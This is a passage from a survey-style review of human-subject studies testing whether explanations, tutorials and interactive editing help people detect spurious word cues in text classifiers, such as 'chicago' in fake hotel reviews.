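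Participants saw one text at a time, with up to three words or phrases highlighted for each classifier, and chose the more reasonable classifier. Both classifiers had always predicted the same label. A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, a wrong choice scored -1 or -0.5 in the same way, and no preference scored 0. The researchers compared seven explanation methods with two that highlighted text at random.

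For the product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. The highest average score was 0.07, and participants often disagreed. Graduate students who judged the scientific abstracts did somewhat better. Two methods that highlighted short phrases scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both classifiers were right, but no method clearly helped when both were wrong.

LIME did poorly at exposing the weaker classifier, with average scores of −0.02 on the reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts. Yet it did best when participants saw only the highlighted words and had to guess the label of the hidden text. When the classifier had labelled a product review wrongly, LIME's highlights led participants towards the same wrong label, with an average score of 0.64. An explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction look justified without helping people see that the classifier is unreliable.

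These results show that placing two explanations side by side is not enough to reveal which classifier is better. They are weaker evidence that people can't notice spurious patterns, because an undertrained classifier may have no single flaw to notice, and participants judged each pair from only one text.

### Belief bias

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that earlier experiments were easy because people could rely on what they already believed. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. The same argument with birds in place of cats is equally valid, but people reject it more often because they know birds can fly. Time pressure strengthens the bias, and crowd workers usually earn more by working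 quickly.

The newsgroup experiment paired a classifier that roughly matched people's beliefs about religious writing with one that plainly did not. González and colleagues tested what happens when the difference is smaller. They used reading comprehension, in which a model picks out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Their best model was a version of BERT trained for this task. One alternative was a smaller model that scored about 20 F1 points lower. Another took the last word of the question and answered with the first occurrence of that word in the passage.

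Forty-eight participants saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. The explanations highlighted the ten most important words, as measured by either plain gradients or integrated gradients.

| Models compared | Correct choices with gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and absurd model | 89% | 95% |
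| Best model and mediocre model | 85% | 52% |

People recognised the absurd model with either plain or integrated gradients. They recognised the mediocre one almost as easily with plain gradients, but did no better than guessing with integrated gradients. Belief bias can explain why the mediocre model was harder to recognise, but not why the method mattered. Participants' comments may help explain the difference between methods. With the mediocre model, about half of the comments on integrated gradients included complaints that irrelevant words were highlighted, compared with about 15% of those on plain gradients.

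In a separate simulation experiment, 123 participants predicted a model's answers and saw its actual answer after each question. Without explanations, they predicted the absurd model's answer only 16% of the time. They still gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though the feedback repeatedly showed them that the model did not answer sensibly.

With highlights, participants predicted the absurd model's answer 58% of the time using integrated gradients and 69% using plain gradients. So highlights can lead people to predict an answer other than the one they think is right. But the highlighted words may often have included the model's answer, so some participants could have copied it without working out the rule.

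### Why some people notice and others do not

An absurd cue clearly helps people notice a problem, but only if the explanation makes it plain that the model relies on that cue. Readers did well when a classifier relied on message headers or repeated a word from the question, and badly when it was merely undertrained. A tag on a dog photograph is also absurd, yet participants in that study who had not been warned did not firmly reject the models.

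Seeing a better classifier alongside the faulty one also seems to help, though no experiment here tested this by showing the same faulty classifier with and without a better one. The students who judged the wolf classifier succeeded without a comparison, while the people who compared classifiers for product reviews had one and still failed. A second classifier probably helps most when the explanations differ in ways readers can judge, such as "posting" in one and "God" in the other. A developer often has only one classifier and does not yet know what to remove from the training data to make a second.

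Warnings are the only one of these factors that a study assigned at random, and their effect was small. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 for people who saw concept scores, and left it unchanged for everyone else. A suspicion seems to be most useful when the explanation names the suspected pattern. For text, such an explanation would be a score for how much a classifier relies on city names, rather than highlighted reviews in which a city name sometimes appears.

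Ravuru and Srivastava's program UNMASK can name possible spurious patterns when nobody already suspects one. It describes each pattern in words and gives a brief reason for suspecting it. A person can then judge a list of candidates instead of having to spot them, but the program's later tests are still needed to show which ones the classifier uses.

There is better evidence that the choice of texts matters. In the newsgroup experiment, participants saw the same classifiers and the same kind of explanation whether the messages were random or selected, so the large improvement must have come from the selection. A simple calculation suggests how chance could have hurt the people who saw random messages. If "posting" occurs in 22% of messages, the probability that six random messages all lack it is

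(1 − 0.22)⁶ ≈ 0.23

so almost a quarter of those readers would never have seen the word, although they might have seen another bad one.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend looking at examples that contain the suspected cue and explaining the label associated with it. For "chicago", that would mean reviews that mention the city, with highlights for the label "deceptive". Readers who don't already suspect a cue can't follow this advice and have to rely on a selection rule like SP-LIME's, which can give weight to a word only if the explanations already mark it as important.

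### Rejecting a feature that is valid

It also matters how often people reject a sound classifier. The experiments in which people chose between two classifiers cannot measure this, because one was always worse.

A warning lowered the median rating of the sound dog breed model from 4 to 3, both for people who saw concept scores and for those who saw only predictions, with no explanation. Among those who saw concept scores, the faulty model's median also fell by one point, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning. The warning may therefore have made these participants more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Among warned participants who saw only predictions, the sound model received a lower median than the faulty one.

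Influential training images lowered trust in the sound model as much as in the faulty one. Unwarned participants who saw these images gave both models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw no explanations.

People can also reject an explanation because of how it looks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that participants sometimes marked a classifier down for a highlight that started or stopped in an odd place. In one abstract, the highlight covered "algorithm", which was good evidence for the computer science label, but left out "greedy" before it, splitting a standard term in the field. Between two about equally sensible explanations, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. A classifier that relied on a few highly relevant phrases could therefore look less reasonable than one that used many.

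Many of the complaints about irrelevant words in the study by González and colleagues may be false alarms. Participants had to describe how the worse model would fail, but with integrated gradients, when the alternative was mediocre, they mistook the better model for the worse one 48% of the time and so criticised the wrong model.

People can do most of these tasks themselves, such as recognising praise in a product review, so they had some basis for calling a word irrelevant. They have much less basis when judging whether a hotel review is honest, and those who reject words that seem like strange clues would reject "floor" along with "chicago". Removing "floor" could make a classifier worse at recognising honest reviews.

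## Teaching people a classifier's patterns before they decide

Lai and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on the hotel review classifier's patterns before asking them to judge new reviews, so that they would have a better basis for judging words like "floor". They hoped participants would learn the useful patterns and correct the spurious ones.

### What the tutorials contained

One tutorial was a page of six written guidelines, based on published findings from linear classifiers. According to the guidelines, genuine reviews are more concrete and say more about the layout of the hotel, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location". Fake reviews tend to have:

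- more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband, business or a vacation
- stronger emotion, whether favourable or unfavourable
- more verbs
- more superlatives, such as "cleanest" and "worst"
- more phrases like "what a lovely day!"

Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on this page. None of the guidelines named the city, so people who read only the guidelines did not learn that "chicago" counted towards "deceptive".

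The other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. For each one, participants decided whether it was genuine or deceptive. They then saw the correct label, the predicted label, signed highlights on the ten most important words, and a sentence listing the red and green words. They could continue after ten seconds.

Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews at random, by SP-LIME's coverage rule, or by a new rule based on spaced repetition. In a fifth tutorial, people saw the guidelines both before and after ten reviews chosen by spaced repetition.

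### Spaced repetition

People tend to remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. Lai and colleagues therefore changed SP-LIME's rule so that a word counts only if it comes back later in the tutorial. Their program looks for the sequence of ten reviews, S, that maximises

Σⱼ Uⱼ(S) · Iⱼ

where Iⱼ is the overall importance of word j, as in SP-LIME. Uⱼ(S) is 1 if

max{k : Wₖⱼ > 0} − min{k : Wₖⱼ > 0} ≥ 3

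and 0 otherwise. Wₖⱼ is the size of word j's score in the k-th review of the tutorial, and is zero if the word is not highlighted there. A word therefore earns credit only if its first and last highlighted appearances are at least three places apart.

The table compares the two rules for three words in an invented tutorial.

| Word | Importance | Reviews in which it is highlighted | Credit for coverage | Credit for spaced repetition |
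|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicago | 3 | 2nd and 6th | 3 | 3 |
| luxury | 2 | 4th and 5th | 2 | 0 |
| floor | 1.5 | 8th | 1.5 | 0 |

"Luxury" gets no credit for spaced repetition because its two appearances are next to each other. Moving the fifth review to seventh place would add the missing 2 points without changing the coverage score.

### Tutorials without further help

In the first experiment, Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to one of the five tutorials or to no training, with 80 people in each group. Everyone then judged 20 reviews from the test set without any help. They received $2.50 plus five cents for each correct answer.

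People who took a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the linear classifier. All five tutorial groups scored higher than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines group and the random-examples group. Which of the six groups people were in explained about 3% of the variation in their scores.

No tutorial was significantly better than another, so the results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate rules for selecting examples, but they also do not show that random examples teach better. One likely explanation is that the most important words are also common. With ten highlighted words in each of ten reviews, a word like "chicago" will probably recur even if the reviews are chosen at random.

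The guidelines worked about as well as the examples, even though they left out the city's name. People can apparently gain about as much from general advice as from seeing the classifier's words. The guidelines may be the safer choice for someone who will later judge reviews of hotels in other cities, but "husband" could be just as specific to these fake reviews as "chicago".

People's ratings of the tutorials did not reliably reflect how much they had learned. Of the 400 people who took a tutorial, 73.8% called it useful, as did 90% of those who took the combined tutorial. Participants rated random examples significantly less useful than the guidelines or the combined tutorial, but random examples produced one of the two clear improvements in accuracy.

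### What learners remembered

Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students take a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews. Each student took one of four tutorials: the guidelines, examples chosen by SP-LIME, examples chosen by spaced repetition, or the combined version. Four students took each tutorial, and all 16 explained each decision aloud before making it.

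All eight students who had seen the guidelines remembered a few of the rules and used them. But the four who had seen only the guidelines said there were too many rules to remember, and participants wanted to look at the guidelines while judging the reviews.

Seven of the 12 students who had seen examples memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", but could not "find a rhyme or reason" for the words. All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words counted the way they did.

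Some students formed more general theories. One rejected a review because it "didn't have anything specific to offer". This is close to one of the guidelines, although the student had not seen them. Another decided that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

These ways of learning would matter when the cues conflict, as in an honest review of a New York hotel that compares the room with one in Chicago. A student who had memorised "Chicago is deceptive" would make the same mistake as the classifier, while one who looked for specific details would probably count the comparison as a detail and believe the guest.

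The interviews also showed that some students had not read the instructions and thought a computer had written the fake reviews. For the large experiments, Lai and colleagues added questions to check whether people understood what a deceptive review was and could tell red highlights from green ones.

### Highlights after a tutorial

Since people struggled to remember the patterns, the second experiment gave them help while they decided. Another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with one of six levels of real-time assistance:

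1. no help
2. unsigned highlights
3. signed highlights
4. signed highlights and the predicted label
5. the same, with the option to open the guidelines
6. the same, with a statement that the classifier was about 86% accurate

Unsigned highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Signed highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%, and none of the additions raised it significantly further.

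Signed highlights may have helped people without teaching them the patterns, because a reader can often work out the predicted label by comparing the amounts of red and green. This would also explain why showing the predicted label added little. Following the colours works well on reviews from the same collection, but in a conflict case it leads the reader to repeat the classifier's mistake.

Lai and colleagues also counted how many people beat the linear classifier on the 20 reviews each person judged. Only 2 of 480 did in the first experiment, compared with 26 of the 320 who saw signed highlights in the second. The researchers took this as a sign that people and classifiers together might outperform classifiers alone.

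But with only 20 reviews, some people will beat the classifier by luck. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of judging each review correctly, the classifier has an 86.3% chance, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person would then score higher than the classifier about 7% of the time, close to the observed 8.1%. For someone with 60% accuracy, the chance is about 1.6%. The rise from 2 people to 26 therefore probably reflects the higher average accuracy, and does not show that those 26 had learned to recognise the classifier's errors.

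More encouragingly, participants who saw predictions trusted the correct ones more than the incorrect ones. They may have noticed something wrong with some of the incorrect predictions, but the result does not show whether they recognised an unreliable word or just found those reviews easier to judge.

### Learning from a simpler classifier

The third experiment tested whether people learn more from a linear classifier or from BERT, which is more accurate. All 480 participants saw highlighted words while judging reviews, and half first took a tutorial with examples chosen by spaced repetition. The highlights came from the linear classifier's weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention weights.

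People did best with the linear classifier's words and worst with BERT's attention, and all the differences were significant. Attention was at a disadvantage because its highlights have to be unsigned, so their colour cannot show which class a word supports. But LIME's highlights were signed, so colour cannot explain why people did better with the linear classifier's words than with LIME's.

This may be because the linear classifier treats a word the same way in every review, so a person can learn the colour of "chicago" once and use it again. What people learn about a word from BERT may not carry over to the next review. LIME can also misrepresent what BERT relied on.

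The tutorial improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlights, to about 70% at best. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that tutorials help, because it compared people who had the same highlights and differed only in training. But scores depended more on the kind of highlights, which explained about 13% of the variation, than on the tutorial, which explained about 5%.

In an earlier experiment without a full tutorial, people who received stronger hints, such as predicted labels, did about as well as the best groups here. Lai and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a tutorial is that it lets people do well with signed highlights alone, so they keep more control over the decision.

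### Why the experiments did not measure correction

Lai and colleagues wanted people to correct spurious patterns, but the tutorials gave them little chance to learn how. Each tutorial used ten reviews from the classifier's training data, on which it made few errors, and it was right about all ten. Whenever a participant saw "chicago" in red in a review that the classifier called deceptive, the review was deceptive, so the natural lesson was to trust the word as a sign of deception.

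The final test could not show whether people would reject the word "chicago" when it was misleading, because the test reviews came from the same 20 Chicago hotels as the training data. The linear classifier was wrong on 13.7% of the test reviews, so each participant would have seen about three errors in 20 reviews, not all of them due to a spurious pattern. A participant who had learned to distrust "chicago" could even have scored lower than one who accepted it.

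The results therefore show that a tutorial can help people use a classifier's patterns where those patterns work. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the reviews randomly was a limitation, and suggest that people might be better at correcting errors when the test texts differ from the training data. Testing this would require reviews of hotels in other cities.

### Teaching with patterns instead of single words

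A highlighted word can mislead when its meaning depends on its neighbours. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) studied a classifier whose features are short patterns, such as "nothing" followed by a favourable word. The classifier adds the weights of the patterns it finds and converts the total t into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Their example is the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant".

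| Pattern in the sentence | Weight towards "favourable" |
|---|---|
| A favourable word ("better") | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed by a favourable word | −0.9 |
| Constant | −0.1 |

The total is 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.57 that the review is favourable. In an explanation that only lists the weights, "better" looks like the main reason, but two other patterns involving "nothing" have cancelled out its effect.

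Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed AXPLR, a method that treats the patterns as arguments that support or attack each other. In the version they used for teaching, general patterns add to or subtract from the more specific patterns that contain them. For "nothing better", the result is −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.1, so the phrase counts slightly against a favourable label and "hot sausages" becomes the main reason.

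People found these adjusted scores more sensible. For clothing reviews, the scores of matching phrases correlated with people's ratings of those phrases at 0.63, compared with 0.53 for the plain weights.

The researchers also tested whether AXPLR helped people learn, by asking 100 workers to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Each person judged ten reviews, took a tutorial with ten other reviews, judged the first ten again without help, and then judged them once more with explanations but no predicted labels. Each time they judged the reviews again, they could see their previous answers. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of ten.

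| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, without help | After it, with explanations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a linear classifier | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Plain list of patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR with patterns that users could expand | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The tutorials alone produced no significant improvement, but the explanations shown during the decision did. No type of explanation worked better than the others. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit like the one Lai and colleagues found. Everyone took a tutorial, so the experiment also cannot show whether people needed one to benefit from the explanations. Because participants judged the same ten reviews three times, some may have stuck to their earlier answers.

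One person who scored eight out of ten with the linear classifier's highlights was asked how they had recognised a fake, and answered, "If it has more red than green". This person was copying the classifier's prediction without learning anything about reviews.

Another successful participant, who had used AXPLR, thought that fake reviews repeated the word "Chicago" so that search engines would find them. This explanation is wrong for these fakes, since paid workers wrote them for a research study. But it gives a better rule than memorising the word, because someone who believed it would expect fake reviews of Houston hotels to repeat "Houston".

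### Telling people why an odd word works

The students who saw examples were confused, which suggests that people need to know why a word predicts a label. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) used Amazon product reviews to test ways of explaining this. In these reviews, "problems" predicts a favourable opinion, partly because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" predicts an unfavourable one, because buyers expect a car part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

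The researchers trained a linear classifier for each of five product categories and collected words that were useful to it but had a surprising or unclear association with the label. To find such words automatically, they asked a language model which sentiment each word seemed to convey. Its answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements of 600 words.

They then divided 300 people into six groups and showed each person four of the odd words. One group received no help, and the others received one or two of these tools:

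- a pie chart of the share of favourable and unfavourable training reviews containing the word
- 25 favourable and 25 unfavourable reviews that used the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for "minutes"

Participants said which sentiment the word predicted, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. People without tools chose the right sentiment half the time, the rate expected from guessing. They both chose the right sentiment and accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time.

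The table shows where each tool led to a significant improvement over no help.

| Tool | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and accepted the word | Valid situations described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and example reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart showed people what the word predicted, but those who saw only the chart struggled to explain why the word predicted it. They did not rate the chart as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tools. Phrases gave people possible reasons, and combining phrases with the chart worked best. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

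These results are promising for useful words that people might otherwise reject, such as "floor" in the hotel reviews. They provide little evidence about spurious words, because Qu and colleagues chose only words that the classifier was right to use. Although participants did not know it, the correct answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes, so someone who accepted every word would have made no mistakes on that question.

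The pie chart could even make a spurious pattern more convincing, because it shows proportions in the training data. For "posting" in the newsgroup messages, the chart would be 99% Atheism. Example messages would be more useful, because readers could see that the word came from a header line. If a second source of data were available, a chart for each source would also help, since a spurious word's proportions would differ between them.

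### Explanations that match what people already believe

Another approach is to explain predictions in terms people already use. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. Interviewees trusted short, plainly worded reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted reviews that were long and detailed or kept urging readers to buy.

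The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which labelled a review as real or fake and used such cues to explain its decision. They also told it to turn this into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. In one case, ChatGPT called a review fake because the writer claimed to have bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

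They called this approach MIND-X and asked 166 people to compare its written explanations with highlighted words from a different classifier. Each person rated six pairs on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The written explanations averaged 1.31 for being understandable, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for helping with decisions. These ratings were so closely related that they may reflect a single overall preference.

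People clearly liked the written explanations more, but Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improved their decisions. ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so there were no mistakes to catch. The researchers designed the explanations to match how people reason, but did not check whether the explanations reflected what had determined the label.

An explanation built this way could hide a spurious pattern. If a classifier relied on "chicago", the explanation might say that the review sounded like an advertisement. The reader would find that reasonable and never learn that the classifier relied on the city's name. The people's own cues may also be unreliable. One interviewee admitted that they had believed fake reviews were long and polished, but later learned that this was not always true. In the hotel collection, concrete detail is a sign of an honest review,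 though that collection contains a different kind of fake review.

### Learning from wrong explanations

A tutorial can teach the wrong lesson if it gives a bad reason for a correct answer. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without help from an AI system, then six more alone.

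The AI system always labeled the building's style correctly, but one group received explanations that justified the label, such as Art Nouveau, with features of another style. The researchers chose features that appeared to be in the photograph, so people could not easily reject them. A second group received correct explanations, a third received only labels, and a fourth had no help.

Afterwards, the 40 participants in each group described the three styles in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions for accuracy, and its scores agreed well with those of two people.

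| Help in the middle stage | Accuracy with help | Later accuracy alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Labels only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Labels and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Labels and incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm from incorrect explanations a "misinformation effect". People who received incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who saw only labels. While the AI system was helping them, they also did significantly worse than people who received correct explanations.

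The evidence for lasting harm to accuracy is weaker. In the final stage, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points below those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored about the same as people who had seen only labels, and higher than people who had received no help. Their descriptions were not significantly worse than those of the group with correct explanations or the group without help.

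Participants could also open a correct description of the styles during the middle stage, which may have limited the damage. Many probably learned from the correct label next to each building and paid less attention to the text. So the experiment suggests that people can learn to give correct answers while picking up some wrong reasons for them.

Learning from a spurious pattern is similar, because the correct label makes a bad reason look reliable. But "chicago" does predict the label in the hotel collection, so a learner who relies on it will keep getting good results there, whereas the false features in the building experiment gave learners no such advantage. A spurious word may therefore be harder to unlearn, although this experiment does not test that.

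### Teaching where a classifier fails

Lai and colleagues recommend that tutorials cover a classifier's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and prepare people for texts on which it may behave differently. For the hotel classifier, a tutorial might include a genuine review of a New York hotel that mentions Chicago as a comparison. The participant would see "Chicago" in red and the predicted label "deceptive", then learn that the review was genuine. The tutorial might also include a fake review that names New York several times and is labeled "genuine", an error that a person who had only learned to ignore "Chicago" would miss.

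Suitable examples may be hard to find because a classifier makes few errors on its training data. Developers could look for errors in texts from another source or write new texts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest inventing texts that combine patterns for opposite labels, so that people can learn which patterns matter more. Someone would still have to check the label of each invented text, which is difficult for hotel reviews because any invented review is fake.

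To test such a tutorial fairly, researchers would have to measure performance on conflict cases and ordinary Chicago reviews separately, because people who had simply learned to reverse every prediction that rests on "chicago" would do well on the conflict cases and badly on the ordinary reviews. Researchers would also have to compare the results with those of people who took a tutorial without any of the classifier's mistakes. Including hotels in a city that the tutorial had not mentioned would show whether people had learned about city names in general or had only memorised another exception.

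## Learning by editing a text and watching the prediction change

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict how it will label new texts. Researchers often use this task, called simulation, to test whether explanations teach people anything. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the task to 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One of the classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

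The students studied 16 sentences with their correct and predicted labels, then predicted the classifier's labels for new sentences without looking back. They then saw the same 16 sentences with explanations and predicted the new sentences' labels again. In another test, they saw a sentence and its predicted label, then predicted the classifier's label for an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

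The classifier was right about 81% of the time, so a student who judged each film review correctly would usually have matched the classifier's prediction without knowing how it worked. Hase and Bansal therefore chose sentences so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduced this strategy's score to 50%.

Before seeing explanations, students predicted the text classifier's labels correctly 62.7% of the time on average across both tests. The five types of explanation, which included LIME, changed their accuracy by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, and none of the changes was significant. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to use it.

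Another problem is that an explanation may not apply to the edited sentence. The classifier had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" favourable, and one explanation said that the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that label. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the label unfavourable. The explanation applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict this change. A student able to type in the new words would have seen it immediately.

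### Testing a guess on one review

Editing could also correct the wrong ideas people form from highlights. Qu and colleagues showed eight people hotel reviews with only the predictive words highlighted. All eight were confused, and many of the reasons they came up with were wrong. People can't discover such mistakes just by reading, but if they could edit the review, they could change a word and see whether the prediction changes as they expect.

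Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, built a web page where people can edit the Chicago hotel reviews and watch the classifier's prediction change. In their illustration, a participant reads an unfavourable review that begins "Don't stay here! My family and I stayed here for a weekend trip". The participant guesses that the classifier will label it genuine, but the classifier labels it fake. Changing "looked nice in photographs" to "were nice in photographs" lowers the classifier's confidence by only 1.3 percentage points, to 96.8%.

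The table continues the example with invented numbers for a linear classifier.

| Guess | Next edit | Confidence that the review is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning family counts towards "fake" | "My family and I" becomes "We" | 88.2% |
| "Trip" counts towards "fake" | "Weekend trip" becomes "weekend break" | 88.1% |
| Details of the room count towards "genuine" | "Our room" becomes "the floor of our room" | 69.0% |
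| The family still matters | "We" becomes "My family and I" again | 90.0% |

The guess about "trip" fails, so the participant can drop it. The guess about room details fits the result, but the classifier may be responding only to the word "floor". Trying "carpet" instead would help distinguish between these two explanations.

The last edit shows that the size of a change in confidence can be misleading. Removing the phrase about the family lowered the confidence by 8.6 points and restoring it raised the confidence by 21 points, even though the phrase adds 1.4 to the classifier's total both times. The formula that turns the total into a probability flattens near 100%, so a strong cue can seem unimportant when the classifier is almost certain.

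A person who makes several edits at once can't tell which one changed the prediction. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for a program that identifies birds in pictures, recommends allowing only one edit at a time. Some participants said changing the picture helped them work out rules about the program.

### Hotel reviews with live feedback

Arora and colleagues recruited 173 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a 90-minute study with 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, participants guessed the predicted label, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. They saw the new label and confidence after each edit, and the task ended early if they flipped the prediction. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average.

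Their edits had to preserve the experience described in the review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. The researchers rejected submissions that rewrote too much of a review and checked the others by hand.

Participants saw explanations only during training, after guessing the label. A test review followed every two training reviews to make the lessons easier to remember. The live feedback continued during the test, so people in every group could still improve by trial and error.

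The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups. Two groups worked with a linear classifier and five with BERT. Both classifiers were right on almost 90% of reviews.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses about the label | Predictions flipped at test | Average fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
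| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT | Highlights from an imitating model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | The same highlights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved the accuracy of people's guesses about the label, which stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. But people who had seen the list of cue words flipped about two and a half times as many of BERT's predictions as people who had seen no explanations. They still left more than two thirds of the predictions unchanged.

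The other helpful explanations worked mainly while people could see them. Participants who could see the linear classifier's word weights flipped 36.7% of predictions during training, compared with 8.2% for the group without explanations. At test, the two groups flipped almost the same share, but the group that had seen the weights lowered the classifier's confidence by 3 points more, which Arora and colleagues report as a significant difference. Integrated gradients had a clear benefit only during training. The group with the list kept most of its advantage, flipping 40.6% of predictions in training and 31.6% at test.

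LIME failed even though participants often followed its highlights. With LIME, the first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time, more often than with any other method. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitating model.

### A simple model trained to imitate BERT

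BERT has no fixed word weights from which to make a list, so Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to copy its predictions:

1. They collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor.
2. BERT labelled each review as genuine or fake.
3. They trained a linear model to predict BERT's labels.
4. They took the 20 words with the largest weights towards each label.

Training works as usual, except that BERT's predictions f(zⱼ) take the place of the true labels. The linear model g learns from the m new reviews z by minimising

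(1/m) Σ ℓ(g(zⱼ), f(zⱼ))

where ℓ is again the penalty for a mismatch. Nobody needs to know which of the new reviews are fake, because the aim is to reproduce BERT's behaviour, including its mistakes.

The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the new reviews, but this figure is hard to judge on its own. If BERT called most of the TripAdvisor reviews genuine, a model that always answered "genuine" would also often agree with it. The test with people is better evidence that the list contained words that influence BERT, because using those words changed BERT's predictions.

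Such a list might teach more than explanations of single reviews for several reasons. Highlights can mark only words already in a review, so they suggest what to remove. A list also suggests what to add, and 18% of the insertions at test contained a word from it. The list stayed the same throughout training, which should have made it easier to remember than highlights that changed with every review. It also drew on thousands of reviews, while a participant saw explanations for only 20.

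A linear model may also help because it gives a word the same weight in every review, as Lai and colleagues' results suggested. In the editing study, people who had seen the imitating model's highlights lowered BERT's confidence by 5.7 points more at test than people who had seen no explanation, although the difference wasn't significant at the usual threshold in the researchers' regression. People who had also seen the list lowered it by a further 8.7 points. No group saw the list alone, so the study can't show whether people needed the highlights as well.

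### Knowing some cues and predicting the label

The group with the list was the best at changing BERT's predictions but no better than the others at guessing them. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how the classifier combines them. A person can lower the classifier's confidence by removing one word that counts towards the current label or adding one that counts against it, but has to weigh all the words together to predict the label. Someone who knows that "Chicago" suggests a fake review and "floor" a genuine one still can't easily guess the label of a review that contains both.

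The guessing scores may understate what people had learned by the end, because they include guesses from the start of training. The editing scores may overstate it, since a person could try one listed word after another and keep whatever worked.

The study also did not test whether editing teaches more than reading, because people in every group could edit. Participants guessed poorly, so there is no sign that editing solved the problem Hase and Bansal found, but the two studies used different texts, classifiers and participants. A fair comparison would let some people choose their edits and show others the same edits and results.

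*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this comparison. Its software showed 64 non-experts how small changes to an input would alter a two-label classifier's prediction. One group could choose which features the software changed and how much weight each received. For another group these settings varied at random, and for a third they stayed fixed. All three versions let people generate new examples and provided equivalent information.

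The groups did not differ on an objective test of how well they understood the classifier. People who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration, while those with fixed settings felt they understood the classifier best. Choosing settings is less direct than rewriting a sentence, so these results are only indirect evidence about editing text, but they suggest that control alone may not help people who have no particular guess to test.

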